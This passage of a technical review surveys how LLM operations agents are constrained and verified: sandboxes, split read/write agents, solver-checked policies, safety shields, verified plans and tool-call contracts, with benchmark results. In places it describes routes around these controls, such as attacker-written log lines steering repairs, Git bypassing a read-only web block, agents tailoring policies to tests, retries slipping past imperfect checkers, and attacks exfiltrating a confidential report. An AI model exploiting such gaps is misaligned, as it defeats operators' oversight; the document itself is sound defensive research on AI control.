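NVIDIA tries to close this gap with OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, or isolated environments. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks outgoing requests and can allow a read while blocking a write through the same interface. The supervisor also holds the real passwords and adds them to a request only after the request has passed the checks, so the agent has no password to use elsewhere.

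### Separating diagnosis from repair

Engineers can also divide the work among several agents with different permissions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, do this for cloud operations:

| Agent | Task | Access to the managed system |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Plans and keeps track of possible causes | None |
| Probe | Collects logs and status reports | Read only |
| Executor | Carries out repairs | Commands on an approved list |
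| Compressor | Shortens the collected output | None |

The Observer sees only what the Compressor produces. It decides whether to send out the Probe or the Executor, or to submit an answer.

On AIOpsLab, a benchmark of 86 operations tasks, this arrangement solved 66.3% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system. Yang and colleagues credit the separation of reading and writing, but their system also compresses its evidence and has a new kind of memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separation. The result does show that a system with strict permissions can perform well.

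The separation guarantees that the Probe changes nothing, whatever its language model writes, provided that the Probe's account has only read permission. A filter on the text of its commands would be weaker, because a command such as Kubernetes "exec" can either display a file inside a pod or delete it.

The guarantee doesn't extend to the Executor. The Probe may collect a log line that an attacker wrote. If the Compressor passes it on, that line can influence the Observer's plan and so the next repair. Only the approved list limits the damage. If the list includes "roll back checkout" but not deleting the orders database, an attacker may be able to trigger a needless rollback but not the deletion.

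### Proving what a policy permits

Real policies contain hundreds of rules, and their combined effect is easy to misjudge. Engineers can therefore have a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a logical formula, compare the policy with a limit that it must respect. They write New(r) for "the new policy allows request r" and Limit(r) for "the limit allows request r", and ask the solver for a request that satisfies

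New(r) ∧ ¬Limit(r)

The solver searches for a request that the policy allows and the limit forbids. If one exists, the solver can return it as a counterexample. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", it has proved that no such request exists, so every request that the policy allows is within the limit.

Suppose the shop's limit is that checkout must have between 2 and 10 replicas, and an engineer writes a policy that allows any number n ≤ 10. The solver looks for a whole number n of at least 0 with

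n ≤ 10 and (n < 2 or n > 10)

The solver finds n = 0, the request that would switch checkout off. After the engineer adds the condition n ≥ 2 to the policy, no number satisfies the formula, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". Both versions of the policy would have passed tests with 3, 5, 10 and 11 replicas.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives another reason to prefer proofs over tests when agents write the policies. An agent may tailor a policy to the existing tests, and the policy may then fail on other requests. Google's framework uses the Z3 solver to check rules written in its Common Expression Language.

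OpenShell has a similar tool, also based on Z3. *Policy Prover*, a guide to it, explains that the tool turns the sandbox's policy into constraints and checks whether any values satisfy a dangerous property. Such properties often arise from combinations of rules that are harmless individually. For example, a policy might block all write requests to the web interface of GitHub, a code-hosting service, but let the program Git connect to the same site. Git uses its own protocol, so the block on write requests doesn't affect it. If the agent's access token permits writing, the agent can change the code even though everyone regards the policy as read-only. A solver can find this route only if its description of the system includes Git's protocol and the token's permissions.

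AWS has used such proofs for over a decade, for instance in IAM Access Analyzer, which can check a customer's access policies against the customer's own security standards, according to AWS. On 1 December 2026, it announced a preview of Greenlight, a service that applies the technique to agents. According to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026), AWS wants to solve the problem that agents spend much of their time waiting, because most companies have a person approve their critical decisions.

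In the procedure described in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), a language model drafts the policies from material such as operating instructions, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicting rules and for routes to resources that the agent shouldn't reach. Before people approve a change, they can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. A gateway or sandbox outside the agent then enforces the approved policies, which the agent can't change.

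*AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Greenlight also looks for permissions that are dangerous only in combination. The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says that Greenlight's rules can depend on what has already happened in a task, and that the solver considers every order in which an agent could call its tools.

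Dickson also lists the assumptions behind the proofs, which AWS itself documents. The analysis assumes that the tools' reports are true, so it would not detect an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". It covers only the gateway that the customer names, so the agent might still have access to another one. Some questions end without a result. The "100% certainty" that AWS promises, according to Wheatley, therefore applies only to the formulas. A policy can be free of contradictions and still be the wrong policy, a problem that a later section discusses.

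### Safe action sets

A policy that allows 2 to 10 replicas still lets the language model overload checkout by choosing 4 at the wrong moment. To prevent this, engineers have to determine which actions are safe in each state.

They begin with the safe states, from which the managing system can keep the requirement satisfied forever, whatever the environment does within assumed limits. W stands for the set of these states. In a state s, the safe action set is then

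Safe(s) = {a : every possible next state after action a is in W}

The guarantee holds because a run that starts in W and uses only safe actions never leaves W, and every state in W satisfies the requirement. Each state in W also has at least one safe action, since otherwise the managing system could not stay in W. The proof does not depend on how the language model chooses among the safe actions.

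A program can compute W by elimination. It starts with all states that satisfy the requirement now. It then repeatedly removes states in which every action could lead outside the remaining set, until no such states are left.

The component that enforces the result is called a shield. It can block unsafe choices or offer the language model only safe ones. In the second case, engineers can write a new grammar for each decision, so that constrained decoding limits the model to safe actions. They can also express safe choices as permissive rule lists, which the next section covers.

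### A shield for the number of replicas

Suppose each checkout replica serves 100 requests per second. With n replicas and a load of L requests per second, the requirement is 100·n ≥ L. At each step, the managing system removes one replica, keeps the number or adds one. The load then changes, and engineers assume that it rises by at most 100. A change of d replicas is therefore safe if

100·(n + d) ≥ L + 100

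For 5 replicas, this gives:

| Load now | Highest load at the next step | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 400 | Remove, keep, add |
| 400 | 500 | Keep, add |
| 500 | 600 | Add |

At a load of 400, 5 replicas can handle the possible rise to 500, but 4 can't. The language model may keep 5 replicas to save money or add a sixth because a sale is about to start, and the requirement holds either way. The system must have one spare replica at each decision.

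In this example, every state that satisfies the requirement is also safe, because adding a replica is always enough to keep up with the load. This assumes the cluster has room for another replica. If it can hold only 10 replicas, the load must also never exceed 1,000.

The calculation changes if a new replica needs an extra step to start. With 5 replicas running, none starting and a load of 500, checkout still satisfies the requirement. But the load may rise to 600 at the next step, and no new replica can be ready by then, so this state is unsafe. At a load of 400, keeping 5 replicas could lead to that state, so adding one is now the only safe action. A check that covers only the next step would allow either keeping 5 replicas or adding one.

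### When the load jumps by 150

In the original example, suppose the language model keeps 5 replicas at a load of 400, which the shield allows. The load then jumps by 150 to 550, and checkout can serve only 500. The shield has made no error, but the guarantee does not apply because it holds only for rises of at most 100.

Raising the assumed limit to 150 doesn't help, because the load could then grow by 150 at every step while the capacity grows by only 100. Any reserve would eventually run out, so no state is safe unless the load has a maximum. The shop could let the managing system add two replicas per step, or permanently run enough replicas for the highest load it expects. Both options cost money, and the second leaves the language model little to decide.

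The number of states also limits shielding. One service with 10 possible replica counts and 11 load levels has 110 states, which a computer can check instantly. Fifty such services have 10⁵⁰ combinations of replica counts, even without the load levels. Engineers therefore tend to shield one service or one limit at a time, but separate shields can miss interactions, such as two services that both need the last free place in the cluster.

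### Shields with probabilities

If machines fail at random, the strict definition may leave no safe actions. In the first section's table of checkout actions, even a rollback can cause an outage. But the shop only required checkout to stay up with a probability of at least 0.99.

Allowing any action whose best continuation still reaches 0.99 does not guarantee that the requirement is met. By the earlier calculations, this rule blocks the restart and the patch but allows scaling, because a rollback afterwards only just meets the requirement. After scaling, checkout is in the state "slow" again, so the rule allows scaling again. If the language model keeps scaling, the rule allows it every time, and it eventually causes an outage with probability 1.

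The shield therefore has to keep track of how much risk the run has already used. It starts with a required probability of r = 0.99. Checkout survives scaling with a probability of 0.995, so the rest of the run must now succeed with a probability of at least

0.99 / 0.995 ≈ 0.99497

A rollback reaches 0.995, which is just enough. A second scaling followed by a rollback reaches 0.99003, which is not enough. The shield allows the language model to roll back at once or to scale once and then roll back, because both satisfy the requirement.

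When an action has several possible outcomes, the shield gives each next state s′ its own required probability r(s′), which must be achievable from there. An outage gets zero. The shield allows action a in state s only if

Σ P(s, a, s′) · r(s′) ≥ r(s)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The expected value of r then never falls during the run. Since r is at most 1 while checkout is up and 0 once it is down, the probability that checkout is still up can never be lower than the initial r, which is 0.99.

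This margin is small. If scaling caused an outage in 1% of cases instead of 0.5%, scaling followed by a rollback would reach only 0.985. The shield would keep allowing it until someone corrected the table.

Both kinds of shield must also handle a language model that gives no answer. With 5 replicas and a load of 500, doing nothing can break the requirement, just as removing a replica can. With 10-second steps, the agents in the KIT experiments would usually have answered too late. The guarantee holds for every language model only if the shield carries out a safe action itself when the time runs out.

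## Verifying a plan before it runs

A shield restricts one decision at a time, so the language model has to answer at every step of an incident. Engineers can instead ask the model for a complete plan and have a program check it before any step runs.

### Checking the output instead of the language model

Verifying the language model itself would be more direct. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, built a tool that does this for small problems. The tool prompts the language model with a description of the initial state of a Markov decision process, reads the action from the answer, works out which states can follow, and repeats this for each of them. Once every state that the language model's choices can lead to has a fixed action, the probabilistic model checker Storm computes the exact probability of a failure.

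In one test, an agent had to cross a slippery frozen lake of 16 squares, four of them holes. Four of the five language models had at least a 0.96 probability of falling into a hole, compared with 0.18 for a controller trained by trial and error. The fifth never fell in, but its choices led to only four states, so it can't have reached the goal.

Current language models would probably cross the lake more skilfully, but the method would still be slow. One small language model that reasons at length before answering took over four hours to cover 17 states. The method also needs a fixed random seed and a language model that sees only the current state, and its result no longer applies if the prompt or weights change.

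A written plan is easier to verify because it is finite, has a defined meaning, and doesn't change between the check and the run. The language model is also no longer part of the trusted base, so if a bad plan passes the check, the fault lies in the checker, the system model or the specification.

### Rule lists as permissive strategies

Arya and colleagues have the language model write a rule list, in which each rule has a condition and an action. For the slow checkout, a list might look like this:

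1. If checkout is slow and the managing system hasn't scaled yet, scale or roll back.
2. If checkout is slow, roll back.

The first rule in the list that allows any available action applies. If no rule does, the list allows every action, so a gap in the list counts against it.

Such a list is a permissive strategy, which allows at least one action in each state and leaves the choice among them open. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) developed the idea in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* for systems that make random errors, partly with self-adaptive software in mind. They call a permissive strategy sound if every strategy that uses only allowed actions satisfies the requirement. In their example, a robot must reach its destination in at most five moves on average. It needs an average of 3.5 moves if it first goes south and 5 if it goes east and then south, so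 a sound strategy can allow both first moves.

Dräger and colleagues look for the strategy that forbids as little as possible and prove that this search is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. Arya and colleagues leave the search to the language model, so the model checker PRISM only has to check the result, which is much easier.

PRISM removes from the MDP every action that the list forbids, then computes the worst case over all remaining strategies. For the checkout list, the worst case is scaling before the rollback, which gives 0.99003, so the list meets the 0.99 requirement. Without rule 2, the list would allow all four actions after the first scaling, so the managing system could keep restarting forever and the worst case would be zero. The system model must record whether the managing system has already scaled, since rule 1 depends on it.

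PRISM checks multiple requirements one at a time. Each check considers the worst case among all the strategies the list allows, so if the list passes every check, any of those strategies meets all the requirements. The version that goes into operation is "frozen", meaning that where a rule allows several actions, only the first in a fixed order of preference is kept. The language model then makes no decisions during the run.

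### One list for many environments

Arya and colleagues want to reuse a list in environments that the language model has never seen. Their main test is a grid world in which a robot must visit three goals in order while a moving obstacle patrols part of the map. In 30% of moves, the robot slips sideways, equally often to the left and to the right. The robot must reach each goal with a probability of at least 0.8, respect the order with a probability of at least 0.8, and avoid the obstacle on each leg with a probability of at least 0.7.

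The rules refer to features such as "closer to the next goal" or "could slip onto the patrol path" instead of coordinates. The prompt also forbids any number except 0 and 1 in a condition, which prevents the language model from tailoring the rules to one map. Similarly, a rule for the shop would refer to the latest release instead of version 42.

Before each run, a program called the adaptation manager builds the system model of the new environment and has PRISM check the current list on it. If the list passes, the manager keeps it. If not, the manager checks the stored lists and switches to the passing list with the largest safety margin. If none passes, the manager requests a new list from the language model. If that fails too, the manager defers the run or, optionally, has PRISM compute a strategy for this one environment. PRISM can export such a strategy only for a single requirement,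 so this option isn't available for the grid worlds.

In the paper's example, the worst-case probability of reaching the second goal before the third on a new map is 0.793 with the current list, just below the required 0.8. No stored list meets this requirement either. The manager has the language model write a list for the new map and three earlier maps. The new list achieves 0.822, so the manager deploys it and adds it to the library.

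The language model's first list of rules rarely passes verification. After each failure, the model receives the worst-case results and a few of the states from which runs most often go wrong. One early list avoided the moving obstacle with a probability of only 0.187 on the first leg. The feedback included a square from which 19.3% of runs failed. There, rule 3 allowed only the move down, which had a 15% risk of slipping into the obstacle. The language model then added the condition "not risky" to rule 3, which removed such moves on every map. The feedback never names the best action, because the language model might then hard-code it for that one square. After several rounds of feedback, a program tries small edits to the best lists, such as dropping a rule or adding a condition, and keeps those that improve the margins.

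### Coverage and cost

The researchers measured coverage, the share of new environments on which a list passes. The lists were written for small maps and tested on maps of up to 20 × 20 squares. Those by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on 91.3% of random maps and 89.4% of maps from three families with a common layout. The best alternative, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, reached 77.0% and 60.2%. With GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, coverage ranged from 68% to 94%. Part of this performance comes from the features, which people wrote. On random maps, decision trees reached 57.7% with the same features and 1.2% without them.

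The first answer alone was much weaker. It passed on 76.2% of the random maps but only 43.1% of the family maps, and on at most half of the maps it was written for. A similar number of fresh attempts without feedback passed on 77.0% of the random maps and 75.0% of the family maps. Feedback therefore helped, whereas earlier studies of tasks without randomness had found that asking again without feedback worked about as well.

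On Pac-Man, the requirement is to keep the risk of being caught by a ghost at or below 0.56. No list passed for games of 50 or 100 steps, and neither did any of the alternatives. The threshold left almost no margin, since even the best possible strategy for 50 steps has a risk within 0.009 of it.

Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, and generating a new one took 808 seconds. On the grid worlds, computing a separate strategy for each map took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored list, but less time than generating one. A new list therefore saves time only after it has been used on about nine maps from the same family at 10 × 10 squares, or about three at 14 × 14. Reuse was common. Without generating any new lists, the manager could serve about 85% of the runs in the hand-picked sequences and 95% in the random ones.

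At 90% coverage, the list fails the check in 10% of environments, and the manager never deploys it there. Low coverage therefore reduces availability but not safety, provided that waiting is safe. A robot can stay parked until someone finds a plan for the building, but a shop whose checkout is already slow can't postpone the incident. The shop would have to generate its lists beforehand and keep a fallback controller ready for the cases that no list covers.

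Like a shield's guarantee, this one holds only if the probabilities in the system model are right. Arya and colleagues assume they are exact.

### Plans with branches

Many operating rules contain no probabilities. For example, an engineer must make a backup before a rollback and measure the response time afterwards. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks a language model's plans against such rules.

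The SOTERIA system requires the language model to write its plan as a guarded transition system, a flowchart whose states are stages of the work and whose arrows are mostly tool calls. An arrow can have a guard, which is a condition on the data collected so far that must hold before execution can follow that arrow.

One of their examples is an airline customer who asks to cancel reservation RES123. The language model writes this plan:

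1. Look up the reservation.
2. Compute the hours since the booking.
3. If the result is at most 24, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, stop.

The airline also forbids cancellation once the customer has flown any of the flights. The plan ignores this rule, and the airline's cancellation tool would carry out the call anyway.

SOTERIA translates the plan for Dafny, a program verifier that turns claims about code into logical formulas and uses a solver to prove them. Two of the three things Dafny checks are that each tool call satisfies the tool's conditions, which the next section explains, and that the plan can't get stuck. In this plan, the guards "at most 24" and "more than 24" cover every case. If they were "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would match neither, and Dafny would reject the plan.

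Finally, Dafny checks the airline's policy. For this purpose, the translation adds a log of every relevant call with its position, arguments and result. The rule about flown flights becomes

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

The formula requires that every cancellation c have an earlier check c′ of the same reservation, and that the check found no flown flights. At the end of the plan's cancellation branch, the log contains a cancellation but no such check. The formula is false, so Dafny rejects the plan before SOTERIA calls any tools, and the language model receives the name of the broken rule.

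The plan must include the missing call and cancel only in the branch where the check returns true. If it made the call but cancelled regardless of the result, the proof would still fail, because the result could be false. Dafny treats the reservation and the tool results as unknowns, so a successful proof covers every reservation, not just RES123.

Long plans are harder to get right, so SOTERIA keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and Dafny then relies on the sub-plan's guarantees without rechecking its steps. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed attempts with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

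*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a related system, takes plans written as restricted Python programs, translates each one into a finite-state machine, and checks it with the model checker nuXmv. In the paper's example, a security agent must obtain approval before it disconnects a computer. If the plan lacks that step, CaMeLoT finds the gap before the plan runs, whereas a run-time check would stop the agent only at the end of a long investigation.

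CaMeLoT could express 22 of the 28 policies from an existing runtime defence as checks on the plan. The other six depend on facts that only exist during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file. A plan that passes can also run without doing what the user asked, as happened on 22 of 97 benchmark tasks, both with and without the additional checks.

### How much the verified plan contributes

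He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: airline service, retail service, and long tasks involving files, documents and command lines. They compared it with three other safeguards and with no safeguard. SOTERIA's conformance, the share of tasks without any rule violation, was 100% for every combination of model and benchmark, and no alternative exceeded 93%.

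Most of this result comes from a monitor that checks each tool call during the run and blocks violations. The researchers added the components one at a time on the airline tasks. Success in this table means that the agent completed the task without a violation:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance / success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance / success |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% / 44% | 54% / 32% |
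| Verification added | 80% / 46% | 56% / 32% |
| Sub-plans added | 80% / 50% | 58% / 38% |
| Runtime monitor added | 100% / 60% | 100% / 62% |

Verification alone has little effect on conformance because a language model also carries out the plan and may depart from it. If all repair attempts fail, SOTERIA runs the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor to catch any remaining violations. Arya and colleagues' manager would refuse to deploy such a plan. SOTERIA also has a strict mode that runs only fully verified plans and blocks every call the plan doesn't provide for. In that mode the guarantee comes from the plan, but the agent can't even look up a second reservation the customer asks about unless the plan provides for it.

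The same formulas drive the monitor and define a violation, so the 100% means only that no run broke any of the 98 final formulas. A language model drafted the formulas, and people spent a few hours per benchmark comparing them with the written policies and correcting them. While auditing the results, the researchers still found rules that were missing or wrongly encoded. One of the final formulas restricts Kubernetes scaling to between 0 and 500 replicas, so a plan that switches checkout off by scaling it to 0 would satisfy that formula.

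The plan is more useful for finishing the task. When the monitor blocks a cancellation, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan, including the flown-flight check it skipped, and can continue from there. Without such guidance, blocking can leave an agent unable to continue, a problem that a later section discusses as the "verifier tax". In one retail task, Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards made 11 lookups and then handed the customer to a human instead of exchanging the item. With SOTERIA, the same model completed the exchange.

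Task success with SOTERIA was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative in each combination. The largest gain was on the retail tasks with Opus, from 46.5% to 90.4%. The researchers did not test SOTERIA's monitor without a plan, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the plan. Some gains may also be fragile. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer repair attempts, SOTERIA succeeded on 50.8% of airline tasks and the rule monitor AgentSpec on 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. If violations are ignored, two language models completed fewer of the long file and document tasks with SOTERIA than without safeguards. Opus completed 18.6% with SOTERIA and 30.2% without safeguards.

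Verifying a plan can ensure that it includes a required step, which blocking forbidden calls can't do. Suppose the shop requires the agent to measure the response time after every rollback. If the agent stops after the rollback, there is no forbidden call to block. A plan verifier can establish beforehand that, on every path, a measurement follows each rollback.

### Repair loops and imperfect checks

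All these systems generate a plan, verify it, and return the errors to the language model for repair. The plan does not have to be readable. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model writes the weights of a neural network that chooses the actions, and Storm checks the resulting behaviour. An optional repair step lists states where the network chose badly, along with the best actions. Arya and colleagues withhold this information, but their lists have to work on new maps, whereas the network's repair targets the system model being checked.

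*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) applied the same loop to 70 faulty configuration files for cloud servers and Kubernetes. Three language models produced repairs that passed all checks in 32 to 50% of cases on the first attempt, and in 68 to 92% with up to two corrections. One file described a server with an unencrypted disk. Instead of encrypting the disk, the language model removed the server's public address, which looked like a security improvement. The check caught the mistake, and the second attempt was correct.

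These checks are security-scanner rules, not proofs, and the difference matters more when the language model can retry after a rejection. Retries are safe with a sound check, because every plan that passes satisfies the specification. But if a check wrongly accepts 1% of bad plans, the chance that at least one of eight independent bad plans passes is about 8% (1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077). Feedback may raise this chance further by revealing what the check tests for. Retries also make a bad plan more likely to pass when the specification has a gap, even if the prover is perfect.

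### Probabilities or logic

The two types of verification need different information and reach their limits in different places:

| | Probabilistic, as in Arya and colleagues | Logical, as in He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | States, actions and the probability of each outcome | Tool conditions and rules written as formulas |
| Proves | A bound on the probability of success or failure | That every path through the plan obeys the rules |
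| Leaves open | Whether the probabilities are right | How likely the plan is to work |
| Scales badly with | The number of states | Complicated data, long plans and loops |

For the checkout, the logical check can show that a backup always precedes the rollback, but the rollback may still cause an outage in 1 of 200 cases. Only the probabilistic check can compare that risk with the 0.99 requirement, and it requires a reliable estimate of the outage rate. Companies often have written rules but no such estimates, so the logical check will usually be easier to introduce.

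The number of states limits probabilistic checks just as it limits shields, but a restrictive plan can reduce that number. For Pac-Man games of 100 steps, PRISM couldn't build the full system model. Removing the actions that a rule list forbids left 14.1 million states, which PRISM could check.

Logical verification can check a plan without listing every state, but its solver may fail to prove a correct plan. SOTERIA limits the solver to ten seconds per stage. It also rejects any plan with a cycle, so it would reject "measure the response time until it recovers" unless a single tool does the waiting. CaMeLoT accepts loops by assuming that each may run any number of times, so it covers every real execution but also some impossible ones, and may reject a safe plan because of them.

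*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, found that existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions. One static tool checked workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but it needs the whole graph in advance, and most agents choose their next step only after seeing the last result. The review lists verified re-planning among the open problems. SOTERIA, which appeared later, makes and checks a new plan at each turn of a conversation. On the airline tasks, this raised the cost per task to about two to seven times that of an agent without safeguards.

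A plan can also go out of date after it is verified but before it runs, for example if another team uses up the cluster's spare capacity. *ARBITER* (2026) describes a Kubernetes repair system that therefore checks each plan twice. First, a validator without a language model decides whether to admit the plan, which is limited to adding one replica or slightly changing a service's processor allocation. Just before execution, ordinary code rechecks the cluster's state, including its remaining quota and the number of other repairs in progress.

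## Checking each tool call against a contract

A checker can examine every tool call just before it runs, which is useful when an agent departs from a verified plan or works without one. The checker needs a written condition for each tool. SOTERIA used such conditions to verify plans in advance, while the checkers below apply them as the agent runs.

### A contract for draining a node

A tool contract has the form

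{P} t {Q}

where t is the tool call, the precondition P must hold before the call, and the postcondition Q must hold after it. Tony Hoare introduced this notation in 1969 for proofs about programs. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, attach such a contract to every tool that a language model can call.

The shop's cluster consists of several machines, which Kubernetes calls nodes. Before engineers repair a machine, they drain its node. Kubernetes then starts no new pods there, evicts the existing ones and starts replacements on other nodes. A contract for this call could look like this:

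| Part | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The node exists. No other drain is in progress. The other nodes have room for its pods. At least two checkout pods are running on other nodes. |
| Call | drain(node) |
| Postcondition | Within ten minutes, the node runs none of the shop's services and accepts no new pods, and checkout has six running pods again. |

Suppose node A runs three checkout pods, node B two and node C one. Draining A leaves three pods running until the replacements start, so the call meets the last condition. If B has just failed, draining A would leave only the pod on C, so the checker rejects the call.

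### From proposal to result

The language model proposes drain(A), citing memory errors in a log. The checker ignores this reason. It evaluates the precondition using the number and location of the pods, which it reads from Kubernetes because the language model's account of them could be wrong. If a condition fails, the checker blocks the call and reports the failed condition, so the language model can propose something else. If all conditions hold, the checker forwards the call to the cluster, waits for it to finish, and reads the state again to evaluate the postcondition.

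A failed precondition leaves the cluster unchanged, but by the time a postcondition fails, the tool may already have changed it. ToolGate then discards the tool's result so that the language model doesn't build on it. This is enough for a tool that only looks something up. But if a drain stops after evicting two of three pods, discarding its result doesn't bring the pods back. The managing system has to finish the drain, undo it or hand over to a fallback controller, which a later section covers.

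Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks that use many real-world tools. ToolGate rejected 17.6% of calls before execution, mostly for invented values or a wrong format, and another 11.8% afterwards, mostly because the result was empty. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate was 57.0% with both checks, 52.5% without the precondition check, 46.2% without the postcondition check and 37.6% with neither. The postcondition check may have helped more because many services reject invalid calls themselves, whereas nothing else would catch an empty result.

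Many agents already check their language model calls, but the checks often fail to enforce all the necessary constraints. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, studied 496 places in 40 popular open-source agents where the program calls a language model and uses its reply. To find missing checks, they had one language model derive the necessary constraints without seeing the code and another extract the constraints that the code enforced. People then reviewed the results. About 82% of the places had checks both before and after the call, but the programs failed to fully meet 63% of the necessary constraints, and only 5.3% of the places met all the constraints that applied to them.

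The research agent STORM asks a language model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a reply of "no" in lower case approves it. Weng and colleagues triggered 38 of 60 exploitable weaknesses in running code, and small code changes that enforced the missing constraints stopped all 38 exploits.

### What it means to prove a checker correct

A checker is a program, so it can have bugs. To prove it correct, engineers define in logic which calls it may allow, and then prove that it allows no others for any state and proposed call. The two systems below use Lean, a programming language in which engineers can also write proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof.

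Suppose the shop permits at most m drains per task, and the checker keeps a count u of the drains it has allowed so far. It allows another drain only if u < m, and then adds 1 to u. At the start, u = 0, so u ≤ m. If u ≤ m before a proposal, then u ≤ m afterwards, because a refusal leaves u unchanged and an allowed drain raises it to at most m. By induction, u never exceeds m, however many drains the language model proposes and in whatever order.

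This proof doesn't show that m is a sensible number or that the drain tool drains only one node. A checker that refuses every call would also satisfy the theorem, so engineers need separate evidence that the agent can still do its work.

### Agenra: quotas and approvals

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language with a checker written in Lean. The checker records how sensitive each piece of data is, which call produced it, how often the agent has used each permission, and which approvals remain. Every effect of a call needs permission from two lists, one for the user and one for the application.

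In the paper's main example, an agent may send the public part of a confidential report to Alice once, and only to the address that a designated directory lookup returned. The shop could similarly permit one drain, and only of the node that its hardware inventory lists as faulty. A log line that names another node would not change which node may be drained.

Agenra counts each call against the quota before the tool runs and does not restore the quota if the tool fails. After a timeout, the checker can't determine whether the message was sent, so restoring the quota might allow a second message. However, a harmless failure also uses up the agent's only attempt.

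For especially risky calls, the application can require a person's approval. An approval covers one exact call with its arguments, so approval to drain A doesn't cover draining B. The central theorem about approvals is that every protected call that reaches its tool has passed the policy and used up an approval for exactly that call. An approval can't be reused, even if the tool fails. Another theorem is that the checker admits only effects that both lists permit and that the agent never exceeds a permission's quota.

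The researchers proved key properties of the Lean functions that allocate quotas, record lookups and use up approvals, and the live checker runs these same functions. The Python code around the functions translates the policy, passes each call to Lean and invokes the tool, but nobody has proved this code correct. The theorems also assume that the checker handles one call at a time, which a lock enforces.

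In tests on small applications, workflows of three to five calls took a median of 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds with the Lean checker and 0.76 to 1.52 milliseconds with a Python version. Registering a task took another 22 milliseconds. These times are negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to generate an answer.

The researchers also attacked agents that used an earlier version of the report policy. Without a guard, an agent based on the language model Qwen sent the confidential report in 15 of 20 attacks. With Agenra it never sent the report, but a simple guard that the researchers wrote by hand worked just as well. The agent finished its task in only 5 of the 20 attacked runs, with or without a guard.

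When the researchers replayed calls captured in these trials, the Agenra policy admitted five messages whose text came from the wrong source, and the handwritten guard admitted none. The proofs held throughout, but the policy had no rule about where the text must come from, and the researchers had to add one.

Agenra can also check changes to a policy. Suppose the shop permits one drain of B and, further down the list, one drain of A. An engineer then widens the first permission to cover either node. If the agent drains A first, the checker uses up the widened permission, because it always uses the first one that fits. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can no longer drain B as the original policy allowed, and it can drain A a second time, which was forbidden before the change.

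Agenra tries to prove that a new policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. On 51 policy revisions that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote for the test, it certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified policy can still be unsafe, because it may also allow new sequences. For example, raising the quota for Alice's report from one message to two preserves every old sequence but allows a second message.

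### Checking the form of a command

Agenra relies on a declaration of each tool's effects. Many agents instead have a general command line, where the effects depend on the command.

Some errors are visible in the text of a command. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) presents a checker that tests whether a command has valid syntax, whether the program exists on the machine, and whether the program's help text lists the options used. The test set of 9,930 commands for 482 tools contained 1,986 valid commands from a public collection of examples and 1,986 invalid commands for each of four types of error. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, with a median delay of 2.55 milliseconds.

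The syntax and program checks produced no false alarms and caught half of the errors, because by design two of the four equally large groups consisted of syntax and program errors. All false alarms came from valid options that the checker hadn't found in the help texts. When it ignored an ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors, but none of the artificial errors involved that type. The study included only 42 commands from a real language model, all of them valid, so the 95.8% doesn't measure how many real mistakes the checker would catch.

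Althoubi also studied 640 edits to 224 Python files, mainly to measure silent failures, in which an action takes effect in the wrong place without an error. Edits addressed by line number silently corrupted the file in 99.1% of cases when the text had shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never did so, because they failed if the text no longer matched. A stricter procedure, which refused ambiguous matches, made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. But it completed only 51% of the single edits to shifted or reformatted files, while a procedure that accepted approximate matches completed 98%.

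A tool contract can require each call to identify its target by a unique identifier. A call to drain "the third node in the list" may reach the wrong machine if the list changes, while a call with the node's unique identifier either reaches the right machine or fails.

### Tether: running a command on trial

A well-formed command can still do harm. For example, the text of "python cleanup.py" doesn't show which files the script will delete. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a sandbox before letting it affect the real machine.

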